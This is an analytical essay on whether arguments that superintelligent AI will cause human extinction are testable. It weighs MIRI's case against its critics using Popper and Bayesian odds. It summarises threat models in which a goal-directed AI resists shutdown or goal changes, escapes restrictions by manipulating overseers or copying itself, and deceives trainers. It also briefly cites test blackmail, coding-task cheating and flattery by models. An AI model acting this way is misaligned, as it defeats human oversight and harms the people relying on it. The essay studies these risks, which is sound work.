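# Can arguments that AI will cause human extinction be tested? What evidence would count against them

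## What do the arguments claim, and what would it mean to refute them?

Artificial superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses humans at every important intellectual task. In the ruin argument, some researchers claim that building it with methods like today's would probably cause an existential catastrophe, meaning either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the best-known version at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their version is based on the difficulty of alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers or humanity intend. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) write that if any company or group builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere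 on Earth, will die".

Critics dispute the conclusion that AI will cause human extinction, and some also question whether it can be tested. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there is "no standard argument to respond to". To judge such complaints, we need to know what proponents claim and what would refute it.

### The argument in five points

The closest thing to a standard statement of the argument is MIRI's *The Problem*. MIRI published it on its website in February 2025 and reposted it on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, a month before the book came out. Four of its five points are premises, and the fifth is a way to avoid extinction.

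MIRI expects nothing to hold AI at the level of the best human scientists. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can add processors to a machine far more easily than evolution could enlarge the skull. MIRI also points to Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. It infers that systems with human-level generality would probably lead to superintelligence quickly. The speed matters because a slower transition would give developers time to study systems that are nearly dangerous.

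MIRI next argues that a superintelligence would behave in a goal-directed way, meaning that it would persistently change the world in ways that produce a particular long-term outcome. It could do this without feelings or desires. The chess program Stockfish behaves this way on a board, revising its plans whenever the opponent interferes and always playing to win. Long tasks in an unpredictable world also require persistence and the ability to get around obstacles. People can be among those obstacles, because switching the system off or giving it a different goal would make its present goal less likely to be achieved. A capable system would therefore have reason to resist both, even without a survival instinct.

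MIRI thinks it very unlikely that a powerful AI system would have the right goals. Developers build a modern AI system by running a learning algorithm that adjusts a neural network until its outputs score well. They do not write its goals directly, and they have little ability to check what goals the resulting network has. MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, the problem of choosing a goal that a powerful system could safely pursue, from inner alignment, the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system at all. It regards inner alignment as more fundamental. It compares training to natural selection, which shaped humans for reproductive success but gave them a taste for sugar and fat that served them well only until people invented junk food. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* presents a more technical version of the argument, in which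 many different goals are compatible with the same observed behaviour, so training on behaviour leaves the goal largely undetermined. MIRI adds that many of the relevant faults do not naturally appear in weaker systems, so developers may first encounter them when a mistake is fatal.

The remaining premise is that wrong goals would be lethal. A superintelligence indifferent to humans would have other uses for the resources people need to live, and a motive to remove a species capable of building a rival. Even if it didn't see people as a threat, its industry could heat or pollute the planet until they died. To explain how a superintelligence could kill people, MIRI asks the reader to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary humans, and so do about two hundred years of thinking in a week. MIRI grants that experiments and construction would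 not speed up as much.

MIRI's fifth point is that governments can still avert the disaster by halting progress towards superintelligence worldwide until someone knows how to align it. This policy proposal also shows that the other points add up to a conditional claim. MIRI makes two such claims, which are easy to confuse. The first is that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". The second is that without an aggressive policy response in the near term, the probability of extinction is "upward of 90%". The second claim includes a forecast that someone will build superintelligence. If decades pass with no halt and no superintelligence, that will count against the forecast but leave the first claim untested.

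Neither is a claim of certainty, despite the book's title. *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison, even though the friend might survive by some medical miracle.

### Three things to attack

A critic can dispute the conclusion, one of the premises, or a causal model. A causal model specifies a chain of events, with mechanisms and often dates, that leads to or away from catastrophe. Refuting one of these does not necessarily refute the others.

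A critic can attack the conclusion without disputing any of the premises. For instance, they might argue that people have predicted ruin from many technologies and that humanity has survived them all. This argument is about how much to trust theoretical predictions of doom in general, and it would apply even if nobody could find the flaw in MIRI's reasoning.

Casting doubt on a single premise can greatly lower the probability of catastrophe. If catastrophe requires all four premises to be true, its probability is the product of theirs, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Four equally probable premises give a product of 90% only if each has a probability of about 97%. If one premise drops to 50% and the other three stay the same, the product falls to about 46%. MIRI would add that many different pathways lead to catastrophe, and any that don't depend on the weakened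 premise would raise the total again.

Some of those pathways lie outside the ruin argument. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) separate the danger of AI with misaligned goals from the danger of accidents and misuse, such as a small group using AI to design a pathogen. A proof that alignment is easy would not remove the danger of such a pathogen.

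Critics also need to check whose premise they are refuting. Swoboda and colleagues begin their reconstruction of the misalignment argument with the difficulty of specifying what humans want. They illustrate it with King Midas, who got exactly the touch he had wished for and could no longer eat. Evidence that AI models understand human wishes well would count against that version, but much less against MIRI's, in which the main difficulty is making a system care about what it understands.

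Causal models are the easiest part of these arguments to criticize, but MIRI declines to offer one as a prediction. It holds that predicting the specifics of what a superintelligence would do "seems impossible today", and Yudkowsky and Soares present the story in their book as one possible extinction scenario. A commenter under *The Problem* on LessWrong gives an example of such criticism, saying that takeover would look "3x less likely" if developers had three years to work with near-human systems before any became obviously superintelligent. That would lower a 90% estimate to 30%, which still wouldn't reassure many people.

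### Falsification

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he admired Einstein's theory of relativity because it implied something definite and, by the physics of the day, improbable about the bending of starlight. Arthur Eddington's observations in 1919 matched the prediction. Popper saw psychoanalysis as the opposite case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his example of two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who dives in to save it. A psychoanalyst can explain the first act as the result of repression and the second as the result of sublimation, so neither act could count against the theory.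 Popper therefore demanded that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand".

He did not think unfalsifiable ideas were worthless. He said Copernicus's sun-centred system at first produced no prediction that could have refuted it, and became scientific once later astronomers worked out how to test it.

The form of the ruin argument meets this standard fairly well. Popper distinguished conditional predictions ("If X takes place, then Y will take place"), which he considered typical of natural science, from unconditional prophecies about history, which he considered impossible to justify. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is a conditional prediction. It would be false if humanity were still alive and in charge long after someone built a superintelligence with methods like today's. But people who hold the argument say "probably". Survival would be strong evidence against a 90%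 chance of catastrophe, but it would not contradict it, just as a dry day does not contradict a 90% chance of rain. Nobody wants to get that evidence by building a superintelligence, so people look for predictions about AI systems that already exist.

Such predictions never follow from the ruin argument alone. Deriving an observable prediction from any theory requires auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and the other objects involved. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that physicists can therefore test hypotheses only in groups, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge. When a prediction fails, something in the group must be false, but the failure doesn't show which member it is.

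The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts the standard example, which comes from astronomy. Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted. Astronomers kept Newton's mechanics and dropped the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, and the search led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. But Vulcan did not exist. Newton's theory was wrong, and a satisfactory explanation had to wait for Einstein. When each anomaly first appeared, astronomers could not have worked out by logic alone whether the error was in Newton's theory or in their assumptions about the solar system.

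Popper accepted this kind of rescue only if the new assumption made new predictions that could fail. The hypothetical eighth planet met this condition because astronomers could point a telescope at its predicted position. He called an assumption ad hoc if it saved the theory but predicted nothing further. His critic Imre Lakatos doubted that even Neptune had been a decisive test. If the Berlin astronomer Johann Galle had seen nothing, he could have blamed the atmosphere or a belt of asteroids hiding the planet. Lakatos thought that large theories fall slowly, if at all, as the research built on them comes to a stop.

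Suppose a critic infers from the wrong-goals premise that today's AI models will turn on their developers, and the models behave well. That inference also assumes that systems at this level would already have the fault and would show it while testers watched. MIRI rejects that assumption, so the good behaviour doesn't refute its premise. Its opponents can defend their view in the same way. If they expect present training methods to keep working and a model then deceives its testers, they can say the test was artificial. Popper's condition applies in both cases, so one should ask what new observation the amended view rules out.

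### Odds

Since hardly any observation flatly contradicts a claim about probabilities, much of the debate uses a graded standard. Bayesians treat degrees of belief as probabilities and call a claim falsifiable, in a looser sense, if some possible observation would make it less probable. Their rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives from the definition of conditional probability, is:

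posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds a person gives a hypothesis before an observation, and posterior odds are the odds they give it afterward. The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a medical example in which one patient in five is sick, and a test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, or a 43% chance that the patient is sick.

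Now take a reader who gives the ruin argument's conclusion a probability of 20%, and an observation that is half as likely if the conclusion is true as if it is false. The numbers are invented, but the calculation is the one that any such case requires:

1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8

Odds of 1 to 8 are a probability of one in nine, or about 11%. A second reader who starts at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, drops to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. The two readers agree on how strong the evidence is but remain as far apart as before.

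The rule also requires that if an observation is evidence for or against a conclusion, its absence is evidence the other way. Suppose the observation has a probability of 40% if the conclusion is true and 80% if it is false. Its absence then has probabilities of 60% and 20%, a ratio of 3, and would have raised the first reader's probability from 20% to 43%. Anyone who counts good behaviour by AI models against the ruin argument therefore has to count bad behaviour in its favour, and vice versa, though the two amounts can be very unequal.

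Most of the disagreement is about the likelihoods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that these depend on auxiliary assumptions as well as on the hypothesis, so Duhem's problem applies to them too. If one believes that a dangerous system would behave well under test, good behaviour is about equally probable whether the conclusion is true or false, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. If one believes that faults would show early, the ratio is well below 1. The denominator is also hard to estimate, because "the conclusion is false" covers both worlds in which alignment turns out to be easy and worlds in which misaligned AI lacks the means to win, and these may lead one to expect quite different behaviour from today's models. Any single figure for the ratio averages over these possibilities, using weights that are a matter of judgement.

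The likelihood ratios from several observations can be multiplied together only if the observations are independent of each other, both when the hypothesis is assumed true and when it is assumed false. Four such observations, each with a ratio of one half, would lower the first reader's probability from 20% to about 1.5%. Four tests of similar models by similar methods would lower it less, perhaps hardly more than one test would.

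### Refuted, less likely, not supported

Falsification in Popper's sense is the extreme case of the odds rule. If the observation has zero probability under the hypothesis, the posterior odds are zero whatever the prior. Weaker evidence can also refute a claim for practical purposes, but then the prior matters. Moving someone from 90% to below 1% takes a likelihood ratio of roughly 1 in 900. The invented observation above is much too weak for that. It made the conclusion less likely, but a person can accept this and still think the conclusion more probable than not.

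Calling a claim "not supported" is a judgment about the reasons people have given for it. Suppose a reader raised their estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction from 5% to 20% entirely because of MIRI's comparison between AI training and natural selection. If the comparison turns out to be worthless, that reader should return to 5% but go no lower, because they have learned something about an analogy and nothing new about superintelligence. A reader who never relied on the analogy should keep their estimate unchanged. Critics often object that proponents of the ruin argument offer little empirical evidence. Where the objection is correct, it justifies this kind of return to an earlier estimate. To justify an estimate below the starting point, critics need an observation that was more probable if the argument is wrong than if it is right.

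## Are the arguments unfalsifiable, as critics say?

Some critics object that no evidence could ever bear on the argument that AI will cause human extinction. If they are right, no amount of research can make up for its lack of empirical support. Some versions of the objection are much better than others.

### The charge

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) asks people who fear extinction, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asks how anyone would know that danger was near, and complains that the usual answer is that he can't prove extinction won't happen. He calls the position non-scientific, which bothers him more because some of its supporters want to ban AI development or even bomb data centres. Andreessen has money at stake, since AI is central to many of the start-ups he invests in (Fortune, 2023), but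 his questions still deserve answers.

Matthew Barnett made a more precise complaint in 2024, in response to a statement of MIRI's communications strategy. Several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of extinction this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, while Barnett put it below 20%. He said that MIRI's researchers rarely made novel predictions about what would happen before the disaster, which made their theories look unfalsifiable. He argued that anyone who understands AI well enough to justify such confidence in extinction should also be able to make distinctive predictions about the years before it, which others could use to check the theory. He thought the record of past technologies justified starting from a low probability of doom, so he wanted more than theory before he would raise it.

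Barnett later co-founded an AI company, Mechanize, and sharpened the complaint in the essay he wrote with his co-founders. Barnett and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky and Soares are making a claim about deep learning, the method developers use to train today's neural networks, and that people can already study deep-learning systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand to see a hostile superintelligence, but they argue that a theory of deep learning is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes testable predictions only about future superintelligence. They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of claiming, after each new result, that their theory had always allowed it. They also compare the pair's reasoning to theology because, they say, it consists of long chains of abstract argument about ultrapowerful beings that do not exist, often in the form of parables, and ends in a stark choice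 between alignment and extinction.

Yudkowsky has set a similar standard. In an early essay on rationality, he urged readers to ask which experiences a belief predicts or, better, which it prohibits. He gave the example of phlogiston, a substance people once believed caused fire. They used it only to explain what they had already seen, so the belief never told them what to expect. Barnett and colleagues accuse him of the same mistake.

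But Yudkowsky's rule allows beliefs about things nobody can see, as long as they combine to predict something people can see. For example, someone who drops a bowling ball from a roof can use the strength of gravity and the height of the building to predict when they will hear the crash. The ruin argument can likewise include steps that nobody can observe. If its conclusion is right, we are very unlikely to observe humans surviving after superintelligence. The critics want the argument to rule out something we could observe sooner.

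### Theories that predict the same thing

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, replies that critics are misusing the word "unfalsifiable". He regards falsifiability as a relation between two theories, which are falsifiable relative to each other if we expect to come across evidence that favours one over the other. If the theory that AI will kill everyone makes the same predictions as the theory that it won't, until the very end, then neither can be tested against the other before that, and it would be unfair to hold this against only one of them.

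Kokotajlo illustrates the point with an internet cartoon about a dog in a burning room. Someone who says the fire will kill the dog also predicts that the room will get hotter and brighter. These predictions could turn out wrong, and anyone who expects the fire to go out would reject them, but someone who expects an equally fierce fire and thinks the dog will somehow survive would accept them. Kokotajlo says that believers in AI doom have made many falsifiable predictions that set them apart from most people, who did not expect human-level AI in their lifetimes, but not many that set them apart from the few optimists who expected much the same kind of AI. He is frustrated that, as he tells it, other people denied that such AI was coming, later accepted that it was, and then complained that the prediction of extinction was unfalsifiable.

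Martin Randall, who debated this with him on LessWrong, offered two counterexamples. In the first, one theory is that Jesus will come again and the other is that he will not. If he came tomorrow, the second theory would be false, but no finite period without his return would contradict either theory. So only the second theory is falsifiable.

Kokotajlo answered that anyone who believes in a second coming must give it some chance of happening tomorrow, while a disbeliever gives it almost none. Each uneventful day is therefore slight evidence against the belief, and enough of them would leave it practically refuted. The mathematics bears him out, up to a point. Suppose a believer is certain of the return and spreads their probability over possible dates. Call the probability they give to its not having happened by time *t* S(*t*). The disbeliever gives this a probability of 1, so the likelihood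 ratio after an uneventful wait is:

S(*t*) / 1 = S(*t*)

S(*t*) must approach zero, because a believer who is certain of the return gives no probability to its never happening. But it can do so as slowly as the believer likes. If they give the return a 1% chance each year, S(*t*) falls to about 0.37 after a century and below 0.01 after five. If they give it a one-in-a-million chance each year, S(*t*) barely changes in five centuries. A believer who won't commit to any probabilities, or who revises them after every disappointment, never has to become less confident. To make such a claim testable, its supporters need to give a date or at least a probability per year.

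Waiting could test the ruin argument's conditional claim only after someone had built a superintelligence. Its proponents would then need to say how long humanity must survive before they would admit they were wrong.

Randall's second counterexample has three theories. One implies that the sky is green, another that it is not green, and the third that it could be either. Looking at the sky will refute one of the first two, but no colour would refute the third. Kokotajlo replied that this depends on which theory the third is compared with. If the other theory also allows any colour, looking at the sky won't help to choose between them. If the other theory predicts blue and the sky is blue, the third becomes less likely relative to it. For example, if blue had a probability of 50% under the third theory and 100% under the other, the likelihood ratio is one half.

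Randall kept the ordinary definition, which is essentially Popper's and which Barnett had also been using. That definition makes the third theory unfalsifiable. Kokotajlo objected that it would also make all the major theories of cosmology unfalsifiable. These theories allow a tiny probability that an observer is a "Boltzmann brain", a mind that forms by chance and could have any experience, so no observation strictly contradicts them. Randall answered that cosmologists can include the assumption that they are not Boltzmann brains.

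Kokotajlo and Randall disagree partly about the word "unfalsifiable", but each is right about something. Kokotajlo is right that an observation cannot favour either of two theories that make it equally probable. Such an observation leaves people's prior odds unchanged, so it doesn't help MIRI persuade readers who, like Barnett, start from a low probability of doom. Randall is right that a theory can easily avoid refutation by allowing every outcome. Suppose one theory allows AI models to behave either well or badly before the disaster, and a rival predicts that they will behave well. Good behaviour would then make the first theory less probable relative to its rival, and bad behaviour would make it more probable.

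Kokotajlo's reply also depends on the two sides expecting much the same near future. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. They found that the two sides rarely disagreed about current facts and mostly disagreed about forecasts and causes. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, agree about the current state of the technology but disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. We can observe at least the speed of progress before any catastrophe. Podcast guests may not be typical, and some of their forecasts concern a time after superintelligence exists. Still,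 the study suggests that the two sides' expectations differ more than Kokotajlo's reply requires.

### Untestable and untrue

An untestable claim can still be true. Andreessen calls the fear of extinction untestable, and he also flatly denies that AI could want to kill anyone, "because it's not alive" and will no more come alive than a toaster will. If no observation could bear on whether AI will kill everyone, then none could bear on whether it won't, even though one of the two must be true. His denial therefore needs reasons other than untestability. The reason he gives doesn't answer MIRI, whose argument never required AI to be alive, just as the chess program Stockfish doesn't have to be alive to play to win.

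A claim is untestable in principle if it fits every possible observation, which makes it in a sense uninformative. Other claims are definite but untestable in practice, because nobody is in a position to check them. For example, the number of fish in the Atlantic at noon yesterday was either odd or even, but nobody will ever know which. The prediction that AI will cause human extinction is also untestable only in practice, at least for now.

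Even so, we should be wary of anyone who is very confident of something they can't check. People usually discover their mistakes when their predictions fail, and a person whose prediction can't fail yet gets no such correction. Cults and conspiracy theories thrive on claims of this sort. The odds rule shows how much a confident person has to justify. Suppose someone began by giving the ruin argument's conclusion a probability of 20% and now gives it 90%. Their odds have risen from 1/4 to 9:

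9 ÷ 1/4 = 36

If that factor of 36 came from observations, then other observations would have lowered this person's confidence, so the argument was testable. They should be able to say what they saw and what they would have expected to see if they were wrong. If the factor came from reasoning, they need to show that the reasoning is strong enough to justify it. Critics have the same burden, since someone who drops from 20% to 1% needs a factor of about 1/25. Barnett's "below 20%" is much easier to justify than Andreessen's denial.

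Reasoning alone can provide some support for these arguments. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, objects to their insistence on empirical evidence. The commenter argues that if a human can think of a way for an AI system to deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry that a superhuman system might use it, even if current models can't. This seems right, but it shows only that such deception is possible, which is far from enough to justify a 90% probability of catastrophe.

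The charge of untestability is weaker when critics use it to oppose drastic policies, as they often do. Many people who want to slow AI down think only that the chance of catastrophe is at least 5%, or that nobody knows the chance, not that it is 90%. If the question is untestable, that seems to help the people who think nobody knows. They would still have to argue that their uncertainty justifies the drawbacks of whatever policy they propose.

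### Gravity and probability theory

Yudkowsky has also argued that some powerful ideas should not have to make bold predictions. In a late 2021 debate, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him what his theory of "consequentialism" had successfully predicted in advance. Yudkowsky uses this word for reasoning that chooses plans by their outcomes, and he thinks any AI able to produce plans with very large effects on the world will have to reason this way. MIRI's premise that a superintelligence would be goal-directed is based on this theory.

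Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was applying the wrong standard. Newton's theory of gravity describes the physical world, so it makes sense to ask for a successful prediction like Neptune's existence. Probability theory is also powerful, but it is hard to think of a similar prediction it led to, and nobody trusts it less for that. With an abstraction like this, he said, we should ask how we know that the thing we are studying resembles it. He imagined someone who never asks Newton how he knows that the planets obey his equations, and instead asks to see a valuable object made using calculus as proof that calculus is worthwhile.

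Ngo agreed about calculus, because its use in mechanics is so clearly defined. He wasn't convinced that consequentialism was defined well enough to predict anything. He compared it to reflexivity, the investor George Soros's theory that what people believe about markets changes the markets. If Soros said his theory predicted some event, Ngo would have no way to tell whether the prediction really followed from it. He wanted advance predictions for the same reason one might ask someone to bet, to distinguish a clear concept from an evocative metaphor. He put the theory of evolution about halfway between gravity and probability theory, since it is partly a new abstraction and partly a discovery about the world. People can easily go wrong when they apply it to something new, such as culture.

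Elsewhere Ngo gave an example of how flexible a grand theory can be. If AI killed everyone, someone who thought of advanced AI as the next stage of capitalism could say that capitalism had been growing more destructive all along, or that, as Marx said, it contained the seeds of its own destruction. Ngo didn't mind theorists trusting their own intuitions, but he was concerned about what other people should believe if they don't have time to absorb and evaluate those intuitions.

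The comparison with probability theory holds for part of the ruin argument. MIRI's point that switching a system off would hinder most goals it might have is almost a matter of logic, and demanding an experiment on chatbots to prove it would be a mistake. But we can't learn what goals a trained network has, if any, by reasoning about goals in general, just as we can't learn whether a particular coin is fair from probability theory alone. "Everyone will die" is a claim about the world, so the argument for it must include at least one premise about the world.

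An AI programmer might understand that it would be more likely to finish its software if it took over the world, and still just go on writing code, because its training shaped it to write code and not to maximize the probability that the code gets written. Theorems about systems that maximize outcomes would still be true, but they wouldn't describe this system. We need evidence about training to find out whether it will produce systems like this at higher levels of ability. Yudkowsky's own standard requires such evidence, since he says we should ask how closely the real thing resembles the abstraction. Barnett and colleagues ask for evidence on the same point.

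### Which versions survive

The charge that the arguments are unfalsifiable is weakest when it compares them to theology. Engineers often reason about machines that nobody has built, and an astronomer who calculated that an asteroid would destroy the Earth would not be doing theology. The book's parables are a matter of style, since a LessWrong user who signs as S.K. gives the message of most chapters in about a sentence each in a point-by-point reply to the essay.

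Some readers of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject, also complain that whenever someone rules out one route to disaster, another takes its place. Listing many routes is not unscientific in itself, since safety engineers do the same for aircraft crashes. Each route that critics rule out should lower the total probability of disaster. The complaint would be fair only if proponents kept replacing the routes they had lost and never lowered their estimate.

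The theory makes at least some predictions about present systems, because Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with their critics about how training works now. They deny that there will be a "simple, predictable relationship" between what developers intend and the preferences an AI system ends up with. Barnett and colleagues hold that "you do get what you train for". They argue that training gives much finer control than natural selection, because it adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly, while natural selection can affect a brain only through the genome. They compare training to upbringing and say that a child raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will almost certainly come to agree.

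Researchers can investigate this disagreement. They could train a model on known data, have each side predict how it will behave in unfamiliar situations, and see whose predictions are more accurate. S.K. already argues from cases, replying that upbringing has been much less reliable at preventing extramarital sex, and that OpenAI's model GPT-4o learned to flatter its users, clearly violating the company's own specification for its models. Cases like GPT-4o are evidence about the premise that training produces the wrong goals. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, because someone can expect training to go somewhat wrong without expecting it to kill anyone.

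The accusation that the theory explains things after the fact is stronger, though both sides can be accused of inconsistency here. Barnett and colleagues say that the theory makes no clear predictions in advance, but also that it would "most naturally predict" that we would catch AI models plotting to kill everyone, which we rarely if ever do. If it does predict this, it is falsifiable. S.K. denies that the theory predicts this, because no current model could take over or survive without humans, so it would gain nothing by trying. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the friendliness of current models as very weak evidence, yet they list blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks as what their theory predicts. By the odds rule, the absence of such failures would then count against the theory. Its proponents could answer the accusation by stating in advance what behaviour they consider unlikely,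 and from how capable a system, but the accusation stands where they haven't done this.

Barnett's complaint about novel predictions is also valid, but in a narrower form. As Kokotajlo points out, whether a prediction is novel depends on who else has already made it. An observation tests a hypothesis just as well if a hundred other people predicted it too. But novelty does matter to a reader who can't evaluate MIRI's reasoning and is deciding whether to trust its 90% estimate. That reader needs some sign that MIRI understands AI better than other people do, and predictions that everyone else also made can't provide one.

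## Why can the prediction of extinction not be tested directly?

The direct test of the ruin argument would be to build a superintelligence with today's methods and see whether humanity survives. If the argument is right, this experiment would cause human extinction. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out in *Extinction Risks from AI* that nobody should run it unless they are already confident that the prediction is false. Less direct experiments have a milder form of the same problem, because building AI systems closer to superintelligence teaches researchers more about it but also increases any danger.

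The experiment also couldn't give anyone a useful positive result. If everyone died, nobody would be left to confirm the prediction. If people survived but permanently lost control, they might know the prediction had come true but could do nothing about it. Survival is the only result that people could observe and use, and it could count against the prediction of extinction.

The prediction also concerns AI systems that do not exist yet, so researchers can only study today's models and argue about how far the results apply to future ones. By contrast, astronomers could check their prediction of Neptune with a telescope because the planet already existed.

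Physicists had a similar problem before the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Some worried that the explosion would start a nuclear reaction in the air and burn up the atmosphere. They couldn't safely test this, so they calculated that such a reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it. They already had the physics they needed to estimate both rates. Kovarik and colleagues ask what a theoretical model would need before it could assess the risk from AI in the same way.

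### The rocket and the chalk circle

They explain their method with a story about a rocket. Alice has built one and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob thinks it will miss, because it is pointed at where the Moon is now and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. Alice and Bob agree to settle the matter with a formal model. A realistic model might require calculus, which neither of them understands and which may not have been invented yet in their world. But they can evaluate Bob's argument with a much cruder model, as long as it includes the direction of the rocket, the movement of the Moon and the length of the flight. A model with a stationary Moon can't test his argument, even if it describes the engine accurately.

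Even a model with all three features may not be enough. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of a model that leaves out the Moon's diameter. The Moon moves at about one kilometre per second and is about 3,500 kilometres across, so a rocket aimed at its centre would have to arrive within about half an hour of the planned time. Without the diameter, Alice and Bob can't work out how late the rocket could be and still hit the Moon.

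Kovarik and colleagues examine a version of Goodhart's Law that applies to AI. Goodhart's Law is an idea from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, if a government judges schools by exam results, schools may teach pupils to pass exams and little else. According to *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, almost any goal that people could give an AI system would lead to human extinction if the system pursued it far enough. Kovarik and colleagues call this the weak version because it applies only to extreme optimization. It doesn't specify how much optimization would be fatal or whether any real AI system could achieve that much, so someone could accept it and still expect AI to be safe.

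The argument they examine for the law has four steps:

1. Any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. An imperfect goal gives an AI agent a reason to disrupt its environment, because it can modify almost anything or take it apart for resources.
3. Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. People would also object to milder disruption, so the agent might find it useful to kill them first.
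4. Restrictions on the agent will fail by default if it is powerful enough, because the real world offers many ways around them.

To illustrate the last step, they imagine a powerful robot that people have told to stay inside a chalk circle. It could promise someone control of the Earth in return for help, or upload a copy of itself to a nearby computer. It could also rub out the chalk, or manipulate its overseer in a way nobody had foreseen.

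This argument starts from goals that people specify badly, whereas MIRI worries more about goals that training produces by accident. But the other three steps apply to a wrong goal wherever it came from, so a good model of them would also be relevant to MIRI's argument.

Kovarik and colleagues derive one condition for an informative model from each step. They add that the modellers must have tried to make the model reasonably accurate, and that a rigorous proof requires a model that experts can solve.

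| What the model needs | An example that lacks it |
| --- | --- |
| An attempt at accuracy | Chess as a model of war between medieval kingdoms |
| Human concerns that are not basic elements of the model | An agent with two actions, labelled "help" and "harm" |
| Surroundings that the agent can change or dismantle | Gather Town, a virtual conference venue made of inert objects |
| Outcomes that represent human extinction | A racing game in which the player can only crash a boat |
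| At least one of the four ways around restrictions | A model of the Earth inside the game Minecraft |
| Strategies that experts can find and prove to be nearly the best possible | The real world |

The last condition is hard to combine with the others. Experts can solve some variants of poker, but poker doesn't let players take apart their surroundings for resources, and human extinction isn't a possible outcome. The real world meets every condition except the last. Each feature that makes a model more informative also tends to make it harder to solve, and Kovarik and colleagues found no example that met all the conditions. They conclude that a rigorous theoretical evaluation might be extremely difficult, while experiments might require increasingly powerful AI. Existing scientific methods might then be unable to show whether the danger of extinction is real.

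They raise this as a possibility but do not prove it. Their conditions rule out some bad models without showing that every adequate model must be too complicated. A model that experts can't solve may still be useful for experiments. Researchers might also divide the question into parts and study each in a simpler model. For example, they could study how agents get around restrictions without modelling everything that humans value. This seems the most promising approach, though someone would still have to combine the results. An agent that escapes restrictions in one model and disrupts its surroundings in another may not do both in the real world.

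Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the law is true. The difficulty they describe also applies to proving that extreme optimization is harmless, which would require a model that meets the same conditions.

### Survival as evidence

Humanity has survived every AI system built so far. How much this counts against the prediction of extinction depends on which systems are supposed to be dangerous.

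Suppose one hypothesis gives a certain class of AI a 20% chance per year of causing extinction, and a rival gives it a 0.1% chance. The probability of three safe years is 0.8³, or about 0.51, under the first hypothesis and 0.999³, or about 0.997, under the second. If someone starts with even odds between the two, the odds rule gives:

1/1 × 0.51/0.997 ≈ 0.51

Odds of 0.51 to 1 are a probability of about 34%. Ten safe years would lower it to about 10%. Survival is therefore good evidence against a large yearly risk from systems that people already use, but much weaker evidence against smaller risks that would still be alarming. If the first hypothesis had given a yearly risk of 2%, it would take about 35 safe years to lower its probability from 50% to 34%.

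But MIRI doesn't claim that today's models have a 20% chance per year of killing everyone. If the danger comes only from systems that nobody has built, three safe years are equally probable whether the ruin argument is right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so surviving those years isn't evidence for or against the argument.

In an intermediate case, AI becomes lethal at some level of ability, but nobody knows which. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that such a level exists and that, if it does, each of the next ten generations of AI is equally likely to be the first to reach it. The first generation then has a 5% chance of being lethal. If the first five generations turn out to be safe, the probability that a lethal level exists falls from 50% to 33%, because half of the dangerous possibilities are gone. But the chance that the sixth generation is lethal rises from 5%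 to 6.7%, because the remaining danger is spread over fewer generations. The numbers are invented, but they show that a good safety record can lower the estimated overall risk while raising the estimated risk from the next generation.

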